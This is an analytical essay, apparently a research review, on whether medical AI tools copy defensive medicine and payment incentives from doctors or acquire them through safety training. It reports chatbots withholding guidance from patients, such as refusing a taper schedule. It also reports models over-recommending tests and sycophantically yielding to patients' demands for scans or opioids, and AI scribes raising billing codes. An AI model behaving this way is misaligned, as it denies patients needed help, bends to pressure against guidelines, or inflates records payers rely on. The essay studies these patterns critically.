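This distortion would be smaller if doctors practised more defensively. If they tested 380 of the 950 healthy patients in the example instead of 95, the disease rate among the tested would be 40 of 420, or 9.5%, much closer to the true 5%. Unneeded tests take patients' time and money and sometimes harm their health, but they are also the closest thing to random testing in ordinary records.

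Deliberate randomness works better still. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) considers software that predicts the results of lab tests to prevent wasteful ones. In simulations, adding some randomness to the software's alerts and reweighting the results to account for it corrected the estimates of how well the software worked. This seems acceptable for a cheap blood test, but few hospitals would choose patients for catheterisation at random.

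Even complete test results would not show why a doctor ordered each test. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) argues that hospital records never contain these reasons, and that no single observational dataset can separate patients' physiology from the way a hospital provides care. According to the paper, natural experiments and randomised changes in ordering practice can supply some of the missing information.

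### Four questions about order recommenders

The incentive to practise defensively probably changed what doctors did in military hospitals, and it affected testing much more than spending. In emergency departments, a large change in the law had little measurable effect. A developer therefore cannot assume that cautious-looking records are full of defensive medicine.

*Did that behaviour enter the training data?* Any defensive testing among the sampled patients is very likely in ClinicNet's data, with nothing to mark it as defensive, because the recommender learns from the orders themselves. Wang and colleagues removed nursing orders and any order that appeared fewer than 256 times, but common defensive tests would pass both filters. The question is harder to answer for driving because Tesla selects its clips, whereas a hospital developer has little reason to discard a routine, lawful scan.

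*Does the model show it because of the data?* A recommender that matches the testing rates of the doctors it learned from must also match the extra testing caused by liability. Copying is therefore more plausible here than for the speeding Tesla, where a wrong speed limit could explain most of what the testers saw. However, nobody has measured how much of a model's testing comes from liability, and the choice of weight or cut-off can easily add more tests than liability does.

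*Does it persist where the incentive is absent?* The nearest evidence comes from models that predict outcomes. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) applied models trained on Taiwanese insurance records to American patients. Predictions of several diseases, such as heart attack and pancreatic cancer, transferred well, but predictions of readmission and admission to intensive care seemed to depend more on how the individual hospital worked. The paper suggests that local care patterns are the reason, but its experiments do not isolate their effect, let alone that of malpractice law.

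Adapting these models to another country can be harder than some developers expect. *Deep into Laboratory*, which describes a recommender of lab tests, proposes international use "by adjusting thresholds". But such a threshold typically applies to the probability that a doctor orders the test, not the patient's chance of disease. Suppose that 90% of doctors order a certain scan out of fear, and 40% order a blood test that helps. Raising the threshold from 30% to 50% removes the blood test and keeps the scan.

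## Medical chatbots that advise too much care: copied from doctors or added in training

An order recommender learns from the tests and treatments doctors ordered. A chatbot such as ChatGPT learns first from text, only some of it by doctors, and its developer then trains it further to be helpful and safe. If the chatbot recommends too many scans, the habit could have come from doctors who feared lawsuits or from the developer's training. The two sources are hard to tell apart because a doctor who fears a lawsuit and a company that fears a harmful answer would both rather recommend an unnecessary test than miss a necessary one.

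Studies from 2025 and 2026 found chatbots that advise unneeded care and chatbots that leave out care patients need. Fear of lawsuits does not easily explain the omissions.

### Comparisons with doctors

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with ten doctors on written cases, including exam-style vignettes and posts from a medical forum on Reddit. For each case, the model or doctor decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, and needed a test, scan or referral. The majority vote of three doctors counted as the correct answer. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, matched that vote 91.7% of the time, and the doctors matched it 90.5% of the time. But most of the models recommended unneeded care more often than the doctors did.

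The doctors had some advantage, since their own votes determined the correct answers. They were also labelling cases for a study, so no patient could sue them. Suppose doctors order a scan for 30% of some group of patients in their clinics, but would order it for only 24% if they didn't fear lawsuits. A model that copied clinical practice perfectly would recommend the scan for 30%, and would look overcautious compared with doctors who recommended it for 24% in the study. A model that recommends more care than doctors do in a study may therefore be copying what they do at work.

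Some of the excess probably comes from the models' sensitivity to wording. The researchers rewrote patients' messages to sound anxious or more colourful while trying to keep the medical facts the same, and the models then recommended even more unneeded care, although colourful wording doesn't change anyone's legal risk. Where the doctors' majority advice stayed the same, their average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, while GPT-4o's accuracy on whether a visit was needed fell by 6 points.

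*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports a feasibility study, with no control group, that tested two small models on 17 real patients in Mainz, Germany. The tumour board, a meeting of specialists who agree on each patient's treatment, made its decision before reading the models' advice. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b mentioned a PET-CT, a scan that looks for active tumour tissue, for 8 patients. For another 5, it required the scan before giving any further advice. The board recommended the scan for one patient, and one other had already had it.

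The researchers blame the models' training, which they say favours safety and reducing uncertainty, but did not test this. Google's gemma-3-12b considered a PET-CT for only 3 patients, although it received the same records and instructions. If all medical writing taught models to ask for PET-CTs, the two models should have considered them at more similar rates. Requests for more examination are not always excessive. In one case, gemma-3-12b pointed out a finding that nobody had followed up, and the board changed its recommendation.

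The evidence on high blood pressure is weaker. *Adherence of Free-Tier Large Language Models* (Polus, Boczkowski and colleagues, 2026) tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with 40 questions about the 2024 European guidelines. Each answered 32 or 33 correctly. The paper describes a "safety bias" in the errors but illustrates it with only three questions. In two of these, the chatbots favoured drugs for patients who should first have had three months of lifestyle changes. In the third, they advised sending a pregnant woman with very high blood pressure to hospital urgently, while the guidelines say that doctors should consider admission.

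One of the two questions about drugs asked for a yes or no, which left ChatGPT little room to suggest intermediate steps. In answering the other, it did say that lifestyle changes should come before drugs. The study also didn't compare ChatGPT with doctors, many of whom might have sent the pregnant woman to hospital too.

### When the patient insists

A chatbot can also recommend a scan it has been warned against because the patient keeps asking. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 language models as emergency doctors, with one of them also playing an insistent patient. The patient asked for a CT scan for an ordinary migraine, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection, or opioids for recent back pain. The doctor's instructions included the guideline against the request. Over ten exchanges, the patient used one of five tactics, such as expressing fear of a brain tumour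 or citing a supposed study. Each model played the doctor in 75 conversations, 1,425 in total.

| Request | Share of conversations in which the model gave in | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CT scan | 44.0% | 39.6–48.5% |
| Antibiotics | 37.9% | 33.7–42.3% |
| Opioids | 27.2% | 23.4–31.3% |

Defensive medicine would explain this order. An emergency doctor can be sued for missing a tumour after refusing a scan, and can get into trouble for prescribing opioids too freely. But safety training would also explain it, because opioids are an obvious danger for developers to train against, while the harm from a needless CT scan is much less visible.

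Two models never gave in, seven did so in fewer than 10% of conversations, and six did so in more than half, with a highest rate of 100%. Developers rarely publish their full training data, but these models presumably learned from much of the same public medical writing. That shared text cannot explain the differences between them, which are more likely to come from size, design or later training.

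Peng and colleagues suspect that the excessive care comes from training on human ratings, which can reward a model for agreeing with people. A model with this tendency, called sycophancy, orders a scan because the patient wants one. Unlike a cautious model, it might also skip a necessary scan for a patient who dislikes hospitals. Running the same simulation with patients who refuse care they need would distinguish sycophancy from caution.

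### Care that chatbots leave out

Other studies found that the most dangerous errors were omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 questions that primary-care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Expert doctors rated 4,249 possible actions by whether the benefit to the patient outweighed the harm. The study used these ratings to score models both for recommending harmful actions and for leaving out important ones. Depending on the model, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

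These results do not rule out over-testing. Wu and colleagues told the raters to consider only medical harm to the patient and to ignore cost, so a pointless but harmless blood test might not count as an error. Many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, and the automatic grader often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, replayed 300 cases in stages, showing AI systems only what doctors could have known at the time. The systems tested on cases from a Chinese hospital included GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model. In 55.2% of the cases from this hospital where a system reached an acceptable final diagnosis, it had made at least one decision that could cause moderate or severe harm. Most failures were omitting urgent actions or settling on a diagnosis too early. The study's harm scale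 could overlook an unjustified test if the test was unlikely to hurt the patient.

A chatbot can recommend too much and too little care at once. Suppose a patient needs ten things done and the chatbot lists twelve, only seven of which are needed. It has recommended five unnecessary things and missed three necessary ones. Researchers studying waste will notice the five, while those studying patient safety will mostly notice the three.

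Something similar can happen with triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of up to 52% of emergencies. A chatbot that tells nearly everyone to see a doctor in the next day or two will send people with colds to a clinic needlessly and delay care for people with a diabetic emergency.

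Doctors who feared lawsuits would be unlikely to teach a model this pattern. A missed emergency is the kind of mistake that leads to a claim, so fear should make doctors send more of these patients to hospital.

Models do seem to have copied one kind of missing care from doctors, which is too little lifestyle advice. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a survey that 137 primary-care doctors had answered in 2017. It asked which preventive services, such as cancer screening or advice on smoking, they would discuss with two invented patients. The models' priorities closely matched the doctors', with an average correlation of 0.83. The doctors gave lifestyle advice less attention than its benefits deserved, and the models gave it even less. The doctors were divided on whether to discuss diet, exercise and weight in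 short visits, with 38% likely to do so, compared with 8.8% of the models' simulated doctors.

Copying can exaggerate a habit in this way, as with rolling stops, because a chatbot that favours the most common answer will rarely do what 38% of doctors do. The models' answers also varied much less than the doctors'. However, the researchers had told the models to act as doctors and follow the standards of May 2017, so they had partly asked for the resemblance. Doctors probably skip lifestyle advice because visits are short, and few are likely to fear being sued for not discussing exercise.

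### Four explanations and what they predict

There are at least four plausible reasons for a chatbot to recommend too much care:

- **Copied caution.** Doctors who feared lawsuits wrote some of the text, and the model learned to recommend what they recommended.
- **Safety training.** The developer penalised dangerous answers more than unhelpful ones, so the model learned to send people to a doctor.
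- **The developer's own liability.** A company that could face lawsuits over bad advice may make its product more cautious, through training or through standing instructions to the model.
- **Exam-style cases.** In an exam question, a patient with chest pain often has something serious. A model that learned from many such questions may overestimate how common serious disease is.

A company may use safety training to make its model cautious partly because it fears lawsuits. The chatbot's caution would then result from a legal incentive, but one that acted on the company rather than on the people whose writing the model copied.

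| Explanation | Caution before safety training | Effect of naming a country where patients rarely sue | Another sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied caution | Already present | Less testing, if the training text reflects the difference | Strongest for conditions that often lead to lawsuits |
| Safety training | Absent or weaker | Little change | Strongest for subjects the training covered |
| Developer's liability | Absent or weaker | Little change, unless the company adjusted for that country | Differs between products for patients and for doctors |
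| Exam-style cases | Already present | Little change | The model overestimates the chance of disease |

The threshold formula can help separate copied caution from the effect of exams. A patient with a 3% chance of disease should not be tested in a place where the right threshold for testing is 5%. A model that has copied defensive doctors may still recommend the test because it estimates the chance correctly but uses a threshold of 2%, while a model that has learned from exams may recommend it because it uses the right threshold but puts the chance at 8%. Asking each model for the patient's chance of disease would tell them apart, provided that its advice depends on the number it gives.

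Research by Liu and colleagues gives reason to doubt that models follow such a formula. They gave four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of diabetes was high or low. Some prompts stated how much worse it was to miss a case than to raise a false alarm, with ratios from 20:1 to 1:20. If a missed case is r times as costly as a false alarm, the model should answer "high" when the chance of disease exceeds

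1/(1 + r).

This is about 5% at 20:1 and 95% at 1:20. The models' internal activity contained enough information to rank the women about as well as standard statistical methods do. But as each kind of error became more serious, the answers moved in the right directions in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording. In most of the others, a larger number had much the same effect whichever error it described. Telling such a model that false alarms are very serious may therefore not make it less cautious.

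The study also shows that the share of flagged people who are ill depends on how common the disease is. With no costs in the prompt, the smallest Llama model flagged 88% of the women with diabetes in the data and 51% of those without it. At these rates, 48% of the people flagged will have the disease if 35% of the group have it, but only 8% will if 5% of the group have it. A tendency to flag too many people that seems tolerable where the disease is common can therefore produce mostly false alarms in the general public.

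### One sentence about lawsuits

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, tested whether a hint about lawsuits could change a model's advice. They gave 15 models 415 multiple-choice cases, then added one sentence to the doctor's note and asked again. The sentence appealed to one of six kinds of faulty reasoning, including defensive medicine, deference to authority and undue attention to a recent case. On average, the added sentence changed the answer in 81.1% of cases, compared with about 24% for changes to the patient's identity, style of language or emotional tone.

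The 81.1% figure covers all six kinds of hint, so it doesn't show how often the hint about lawsuits worked. For each case, a second AI chose the hint it predicted would be most effective. The researchers also counted any change of answer, towards more care or less.

In a separate test with exam questions, Pan and colleagues give an example of a patient with a small lung nodule. The altered note says that the department is worried about litigation and usually records an immediate biopsy "just to be safe". The biopsy was a wrong answer, but the note had two other hints in favour of it, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning litigation.

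Even a clean version of the experiment would be easy to misread. The next table shows what two models should recommend for a patient with a 3% chance of disease. By default, one model uses a defensive threshold of 2%, and the other uses the 5% threshold that suits a doctor who faces no risk of being sued. Both adjust their thresholds correctly when the prompt mentions the law.

| Sentence added to the case | Model with a 2% default | Model with a 5% default |
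|---|---|---|
| None | Test | No test |
| The doctor fears a lawsuit | Test | Test |
| The patient has no right to sue | No test | No test |

The hint about lawsuits changes a model's answer only if the model was not already defensive. A strong reaction to it would show that the model has learned how lawsuits affect doctors, but would be slight evidence against its ordinary advice being defensive. It would be more useful to tell the model that the patient cannot sue. Researchers could do this realistically by setting the case in an American military hospital and describing the same patient first as a soldier on active duty, who cannot sue, and then as a soldier's spouse, who can. They would also need a control sentence unrelated to law, because a model that changes its answer after any hint would otherwise appear to be responding to liability.

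### Testing the safety-training explanation

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), the most relevant study of safety training, examined what models withhold from patients. In one case, a patient has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, ten days of pills remain, and the next appointment is six weeks away. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. When the patient asked how to reduce the dose, Claude Opus 4.6 gave warnings and suggested ways to get a prescription, but refused to give a schedule for reducing it. It did give a schedule to a psychiatrist who asked about a similar patient.

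Across 22 such pairs of questions, five models left out more for patients than for doctors. The average gap was 0.38 on a harm scale from 0 to 4, or 0.22 according to a separate AI judge. When a patient asked, the models' answers included 68.9% of the steps that safety training might discourage, compared with 82.0% when a doctor asked. For other important steps, the figures were nearly equal, at 71.2% and 72.9%.

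This pattern fits safety training, but copying could also produce it. Doctors write dosing schedules for one another, while leaflets for the public refer readers to their doctor. A model that learned both styles would answer a patient in the style of a leaflet. The questions in each pair also differed in wording and clinical detail. Gringras kept only scenarios that had triggered caution in at least four models during early trials.

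Gringras tested the explanation more directly by using public information to rank the models by how much safety training they had received. If the training caused the withholding, models with more of it should have had a larger gap between patients and doctors. The correlation was only 0.10, but with five models it would have had to exceed 0.90 to be statistically significant, so this is hardly evidence against the explanation. The gap also depended heavily on the judge. Claude Opus, which ranked highest for safety training, had a gap of 0.65 when it graded its own answers and 0.06 under the separate judge.

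Gringras compares this withholding to defensive medicine, because a doctor's legal incentives and a model's training may both penalise harmful actions more than harmful omissions. If the comparison is right, a chatbot can become defensive without learning from defensive doctors. Similarly, Tesla's engineers wrote rolling stops into the software before a later version could learn them from drivers.

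None of these studies compared the same model before and after safety training, or changed only the country in a prompt. The first comparison is possible with some open-weight models, because their developers also publish the version that has only learned to predict text. That version tends to continue a document instead of answering a question, so researchers would have to present the case as, for example, an unfinished letter from a doctor. The letter might make the model write like a cautious doctor, but researchers could reduce this problem by giving both versions the same letter to finish.

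### The four questions for chatbots

The military and emergency studies showed that the effect of liability on doctors varies between settings. Chatbots, though, probably learn less from doctors at work than from textbooks, guidelines, health websites and forums, because hospital notes are mostly confidential. A website's publisher has its own legal reasons to tell every reader to see a doctor, and a doctor who answers a stranger online cannot examine them. Incentives may well have shaped the caution in this text, but studies of hospital testing do not measure those incentives.

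There is only weak evidence that the data cause the models' excess caution. Models differed greatly from one another in the simulated emergency department and in Mainz, which suggests that design or later training matters a great deal. Their behaviour matched doctors' habits most closely in preventive care, where the models gave too little lifestyle advice.

gpt-oss-20b recommended far more scans than the German specialists thought necessary. This could be an American habit persisting in a German hospital without the incentive behind it, but the study had no American tumour board for comparison. A follow-up study could give the same 17 cases to specialists in both countries and test whether the model's PET-CT recommendations are closer to the Americans' than to the Germans'.

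## Payment per item: overprescribing and notes written for billing

Doctors may do more than an illness requires because they are paid for it, as well as because they fear a lawsuit. A hospital that earns money on each drug it sells gives its doctors a reason to prescribe more. An insurer that pays more for a complicated visit than for a simple one gives doctors a reason to write notes that make visits look complicated. Models trained on these prescriptions and notes could learn both habits.

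### Chinese hospitals before and after the drug mark-up

China once made selling drugs the main way for public hospitals to earn a profit. Fang, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Physician-Induced Demand*, explain that the government gave hospitals little funding and kept the diagnosis fee at 5 to 12 yuan (about $0.80 to $1.80), but let them sell drugs for up to 15% more than they had paid. Public hospitals made about 80% of the country's drug sales, and doctors' incomes depended heavily on their hospital's revenue.

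Lu (2014) tested this motive in a field experiment in Beijing. Testers described the same patients to hospital doctors, but randomly varied whether the patient had insurance and whether the patient would buy the drugs at the hospital or elsewhere. The patient's medical needs stayed the same, but the doctor gained from the prescription only if the hospital sold the drugs. According to Fang and colleagues, Lu's findings suggest that doctors' financial incentives influenced their prescriptions, and an experiment by Currie and colleagues suggests that such incentives largely explain China's overuse of antibiotics.

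Starting in 2009, the government abolished the mark-up, first in township health centres and a few years later in county hospitals. Fang and colleagues used the delay as a natural experiment and compared the cost of inpatient stays at the two. Relative to the county hospitals, drug spending per stay in the township centres fell by 47%. Spending on everything else rose by 32%, so the total hardly changed. The rise was about 35% for tests, beds and nursing, where doctors have a lot of discretion, but only 7% for medical materials. Readmissions changed little.

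Removing a 15% mark-up would alone reduce a drug bill by about 13%, so most of the 47% must have come from something else. Patients are unlikely to have caused it, since they had no reason to want fewer drugs when drugs became cheaper. The reform also changed how provinces bought drugs, which may have lowered prices further, but cheaper purchasing would not explain why tests and nursing increased. *Intended and Unintended Consequences of China's Zero Markup Drug Policy*, which used surveys of township health centres, also found a large fall in drug revenue. Inpatient care doubled, and the increase seemed to come from the centres rather than from patients' demand.

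The reform therefore moved the incentive from drugs to other services. If the fall in drug spending and the rise in other spending cancelled out exactly, drugs made up about 40 of every 100 yuan before the reform and 21 afterwards. A model trained on the earlier doctors' records would then recommend nearly twice as much spending on drugs as the later doctors, and about a quarter less on everything else. A hospital that compared only total costs would find no difference between the model and its own staff.

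### Chatbots in the role of a doctor

Researchers often test doctors with simulated patients, healthy people trained to describe the same symptoms at every visit. Si, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality and Accountability of ChatGPT in Health Care*, tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) this way in August 2023. They asked it to act as a doctor in a low- or middle-income country and presented nine diseases three times each. It suggested at least one suitable drug in 22 of the 27 trials, but it also suggested an unnecessary or harmful drug in 23.

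That model is long out of date, but the same research group found a similar pattern in later ones. Si, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Quality, Safety, and Disparities of AI Chatbots in Managing Chronic Diseases*, tested ERNIE Bot 3.5, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, in 384 consultations about asthma or unstable angina. In February 2025 they ran 40 consultations each with primary-care doctors in the Chinese city of Luohe, with ChatGPT-4o and with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, using the same two cases. All consultations were in Mandarin.

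| | Correct diagnosis | Drugs per consultation | At least one inappropriate drug | At least one unnecessary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors in Luohe | 25.0% | 0.65 | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| ERNIE Bot 3.5 | 77.3% | 4.09 | 57.8% | 91.9% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 92.5% | 5.50 | 67.5% | 92.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 5.92 | 60.0% | 100% |

The doctors deserve less credit for their restraint because a doctor who does not recognise asthma will not prescribe drugs for it. Only 10% of their consultations produced a correct prescription, compared with at least 94% for each chatbot.

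The length of the chatbots' lists explains much of the difference in inappropriate drugs. If each drug had a one-in-five chance of being inappropriate, a list of 5.5 drugs would include at least one inappropriate drug about 71% of the time. Si and colleagues found that the chatbots' drugs and tests were unnecessary about as often as the doctors'. A chatbot may also list several drugs as alternatives, whereas a doctor has to choose one.

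These results are poor evidence that chatbots learned to overprescribe from doctors who profited from drug sales. The chatbots recommended six to nine times as many drugs as the doctors did, far too many to have copied from doctors like these. ChatGPT-4o, from an American company, also recommended more drugs than ERNIE Bot, which Baidu trained on a large body of Chinese medical text. That comparison is imperfect because ERNIE Bot 3.5 was an older model. Si and colleagues suggest that the chatbots face no real accountability and that their training data may reward exhaustive investigation.

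*Fine-grained Alignment of Large Language Models for General Medication Recommendation without Overprescription* (2025) found that most of the general and medical models it compared with MIMIC-III, a set of US hospital records, also recommended more drugs than the hospital's doctors prescribed. The paper proposes further training to fix this. If that training teaches a model to match hospital prescriptions, it may shorten the lists but also teach the model any prescribing habits that came from how the hospital was paid.

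In one result that does resemble a response to payment, ERNIE Bot recommended an average of 4.45 drugs to patients who said their household was well off and 3.73 to those who said it was poor. The researchers made dozens of such comparisons, so a few would look significant by chance, but this difference was probably too large to be one of them. The model might have learned it from doctors who sold more drugs to patients who could afford them, or from doctors who tried to save poor patients money.

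Researchers could tell these apart by adapting Lu's experiment to a chatbot. They would vary whether the patient has insurance and whether the patient will buy the drugs at the doctor's hospital or elsewhere. If the model has learned to spare poor patients expense, it should recommend less to the uninsured wherever they buy their drugs. If it has learned from doctors who earned money on sales, it should recommend more when the hospital sells the drugs, especially to insured patients.

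### Fewer drugs and more tests

The largest experiment with real patients found the opposite of overprescribing. In June 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026, *Directional AI Advice*) randomly offered a chatbot to about half of the patients who had booked online with certain doctors at a public hospital in Sichuan. They analysed 11,666 visits. Patients with access to the chatbot used it before 17% of their visits.

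The chatbot added a warning 87.6% of the time when it mentioned antibiotics and 90.8% of the time when it mentioned traditional Chinese medicine. When it mentioned tests, it recommended them without a warning 94.5% of the time. Among patients with access to the chatbot, the share of visits that ended in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and the share with a test rose by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Total spending did not change significantly.

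Chatbots prescribed too freely in one study and warned against drugs in another, but they had different tasks. Si and colleagues asked them for a prescription, while the Sichuan patients used them to prepare to see someone who would write one.

The advice also matches the incentive that Chinese hospitals have had since the reform, when drugs stopped being profitable but tests stayed profitable. But when Chen and colleagues sent the patients' opening messages to six other models, including American ones, all six recommended tests far more freely than drugs, which Chinese hospital finance can hardly explain. The researchers blame safeguards that developers add to limit their legal exposure, since a company risks more if its model recommends a harmful drug than if it recommends an unnecessary test. They note that the rate at which the six models recommended drugs without a warning ranged from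 10% to 56%, which would be surprising if the advice only reflected medical evidence.

The variation between models suggests that developers' choices matter, but differences in training text and in how the models word their answers could explain some of it. GPT-4o had a high rate partly because it often wrote that "the doctor may prescribe" a drug, which the researchers counted as a recommendation. Nobody compared the models before and after their safety training.

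The mark-up cannot explain all the prescribing in Sichuan either. The hospital made no profit on drugs and its doctors' pay did not depend on drug sales, yet 87% of visits ended in a prescription. Some of that may be habit left over from the old regime, but many patients who go to hospital need a drug.

### How a note becomes money

American doctors have a different reason to write more than the patient needs. After a visit, the doctor writes a note, and someone translates it into codes for the insurer. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, describe three ways in which the codes determine payment:

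- **Visits.** A code records how demanding the visit was. For a patient the doctor already knows, the codes run from 99211 to 99215, and a higher code pays more.
- **Hospital stays.** The hospital receives a sum that depends on the patient's diagnoses. Recording a complication can move the stay into a better-paid group.
- **Medicare Advantage.** Under this scheme, private insurers cover older Americans and the government pays them a sum for each member. The sum rises with the member's recorded illnesses, and some insurers share the gain with doctors.

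Upcoding means reporting a higher visit level or more serious diagnoses than the care or the patient's condition justifies. Fang and colleagues describe a study by Dafny (2005) of a 1988 reform that changed the price of 43% of Medicare admissions. Hospitals responded mainly by moving patients into the diagnosis codes whose prices had risen most, though the patients' illnesses had presumably not changed. For-profit hospitals did this more than others.

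These codes can enter a model's training data as labels. Suppose 12 of every 100 patients with similar records have a serious complication, but hospitals code it for 20 because the code pays more. A model trained to predict the code will put the risk at 20%. If a hospital with a fixed budget uses the model to plan care, it will prepare for eight more complications per 100 such patients than will occur.

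Payment rules can also affect what doctors write in their notes. Until 2021, the billing level of an American office visit depended partly on how much of the patient's history and physical examination the doctor documented, so doctors had a financial reason to record findings that were irrelevant to the patient's problem. New rules then based the level on the difficulty of the medical decisions or the total time. A language model trained on notes from before the change could learn that a good note includes irrelevant findings.

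### AI scribes and higher codes

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note. Recent tools also suggest codes, according to ASPE, an office of the US health department. In an American Medical Association survey cited by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the share of clinicians who use AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026.

The most careful estimate of the effect on billing comes from the University of California, San Francisco. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 doctors who adopted an AI scribe with 867 who did not, before and after adoption. It measured billing in relative value units, the points that Medicare converts into dollars. Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.07) and 1.81 more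 per week (0.86 to 2.75). The weekly gain is worth $3,044 a year per doctor. Insurers did not reject adopters' claims more often.

Much of that money may have come from seeing more patients, because adopters also had 0.8 more visits a week. If a typical visit is worth two units, the extra visits account for 1.6 of the 1.81. Under the same assumption, the increase per visit is about 2%. Doctors chose whether to use the scribe, so those who expected to gain from it may have been more likely to adopt it.

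Other figures are larger but harder to interpret. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits with one of the two highest codes rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 for established ones. The study had no comparison group, the coding rules changed midway through the period, and scribes spread mostly towards its end. In an earlier analysis by the same company, code 99214 alone rose from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits to doctors' offices between 2018 and 2023, when few doctors can have had an AI scribe.

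Health systems that use the tools report gains too. Dai and colleagues cite an 11% rise in doctors' billing units at Riverside Health in Virginia, a figure published by the company that sells the scribe. They also cite a rise from 3.0 to 4.1 recorded diagnoses per visit at Texas Oncology. Caroline Pearson, who runs an institute that evaluates health technology, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers all agree in private that scribes raise coding.

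Analysts at the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield estimated that AI-supported billing as a whole added $663 million to inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion to outpatient spending over three years, according to HFMA (2026), an association for hospital finance staff. In the 10% of hospitals responsible for most of the increase, the share of eligible admissions coded as complex rose from about 47% to almost 60%, according to Axios' *The quiet billing shift driving up health costs* (2026).

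To check whether the patients were really sicker, the analysts looked at maternity admissions with a diagnosis of anaemia after heavy bleeding, which often needs treatment such as a transfusion (Becker's *BCBS study* describes the method). Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* concludes that hospitals coded more complexity without the increase in care that should come with it. The American Hospital Association replied in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that such claims are unsubstantiated and ignore factors such as an ageing population. Ageing is unlikely to explain anaemia in new mothers, but hospitals may have begun to record mild cases that they used to leave out. The insurers' summary links the trend to AI through vendors' announcements and hospital surveys, which are much weaker evidence than a comparison of hospitals with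 and without AI tools.

### Unbilled work, revenue settings or copied notes

Defenders of scribes say doctors used to bill too little. A Riverside Health representative told Healthcare Brew that doctors often finish their notes long after the appointment and forget some of what they discussed, so they never bill for it. Trilliant Health's research chief said in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* that some doctors may also have chosen lower codes because they feared prosecution for false claims. If so, the higher codes correct for distortions in the doctors' old notes.

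A vendor may also design its tool to raise revenue. Ambience Healthcare, which sells a scribe, advertised in 2025 that its product "drives revenue-cycle performance". If a tool prompts the doctor to add a diagnosis whenever that would raise the payment, that is a design choice, like Tesla's rolling-stop function. Trilliant Health considers fraud unlikely because it would take a conspiracy among vendors or among doctors in unrelated health systems, but codes could rise at several hospitals without any agreement among them if each bought a tool designed to raise revenue.

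Copying is the hardest of the three explanations to reconcile with a *rise* in codes. A scribe that perfectly reproduced the same doctors' notes would lead to the same bills as before, including any upcoding, so a before-and-after study would show no effect even though the model had fully learned the habit. Copying could raise the codes if the vendor trained the scribe on notes from doctors who billed more, or if the scribe always wrote the most typical note and so exaggerated a common habit, as with rolling stops.

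Recordings could settle much of the argument. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio of a visit with the signed note. Suppose that doctors write their own notes for 1,000 visits before they see the scribe's drafts, and that independent coders then judge the doctors' notes, the drafts and the recordings separately. If a high code is justified by 500 of the doctors' notes, 580 of the recordings and 620 of the drafts, then about 80 of the 120 extra codes represent work that used to go unbilled. The recordings do not support the other 40. (Some of those could still be legitimate, because a doctor can examine a patient without saying anything.)

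The auditors could then process the same recordings without the vendor's instructions about coding. If the 40 unsupported codes disappeared, the instructions had caused them. If they remained, the auditors could next train the same model on notes by doctors whose pay does not depend on codes and see whether it produced fewer unsupported codes.

Such tests will become harder as insurers respond. In October 2025 the insurer Cigna began to reduce many claims for the two highest visit levels by one level unless the note clearly supports them. Doctors and vendors now have a reason to produce notes that will pass this check, and AI scribes will partly write many of those notes. A later model trained on them would learn billing patterns from an earlier model as well as from doctors.

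### The four questions for drugs and billing

Money clearly changed what doctors and hospitals did. When Chinese township centres lost the mark-up on drugs, spending moved to other services, and American hospitals changed their diagnosis codes when the prices changed. This evidence is more consistent than the evidence on lawsuits.

Training data that includes prescriptions from Chinese hospitals before the reform, or American billing codes, must contain the resulting behaviour. It is much less certain that chatbots learned from such records, which are mostly confidential. Scribe vendors may well train on real notes, but the studies of scribes and billing do not report the tools' training data.

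There is little evidence that the training data caused the models' behaviour. The chatbots recommended far more drugs than the doctors in Luohe, but the length of their lists explains much of the excess. In Sichuan, the advice was against using drugs at all. For AI scribes, more complete notes and vendors' design choices can both explain higher billing codes without any copying from past notes.

ERNIE Bot recommended more drugs to wealthier patients even though it earned nothing from them. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a habit that outlasted its incentive, but it is weak evidence because the model may instead have learned to spare poorer patients expense. The American rule change of 2021 would allow a better test. Researchers could train one scribe on notes from before the change and another on later notes, then give both the same new recordings. If the first scribe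 documented more history and examination findings that no longer affect the bill, it would have kept a habit that doctors no longer have a financial reason to follow.

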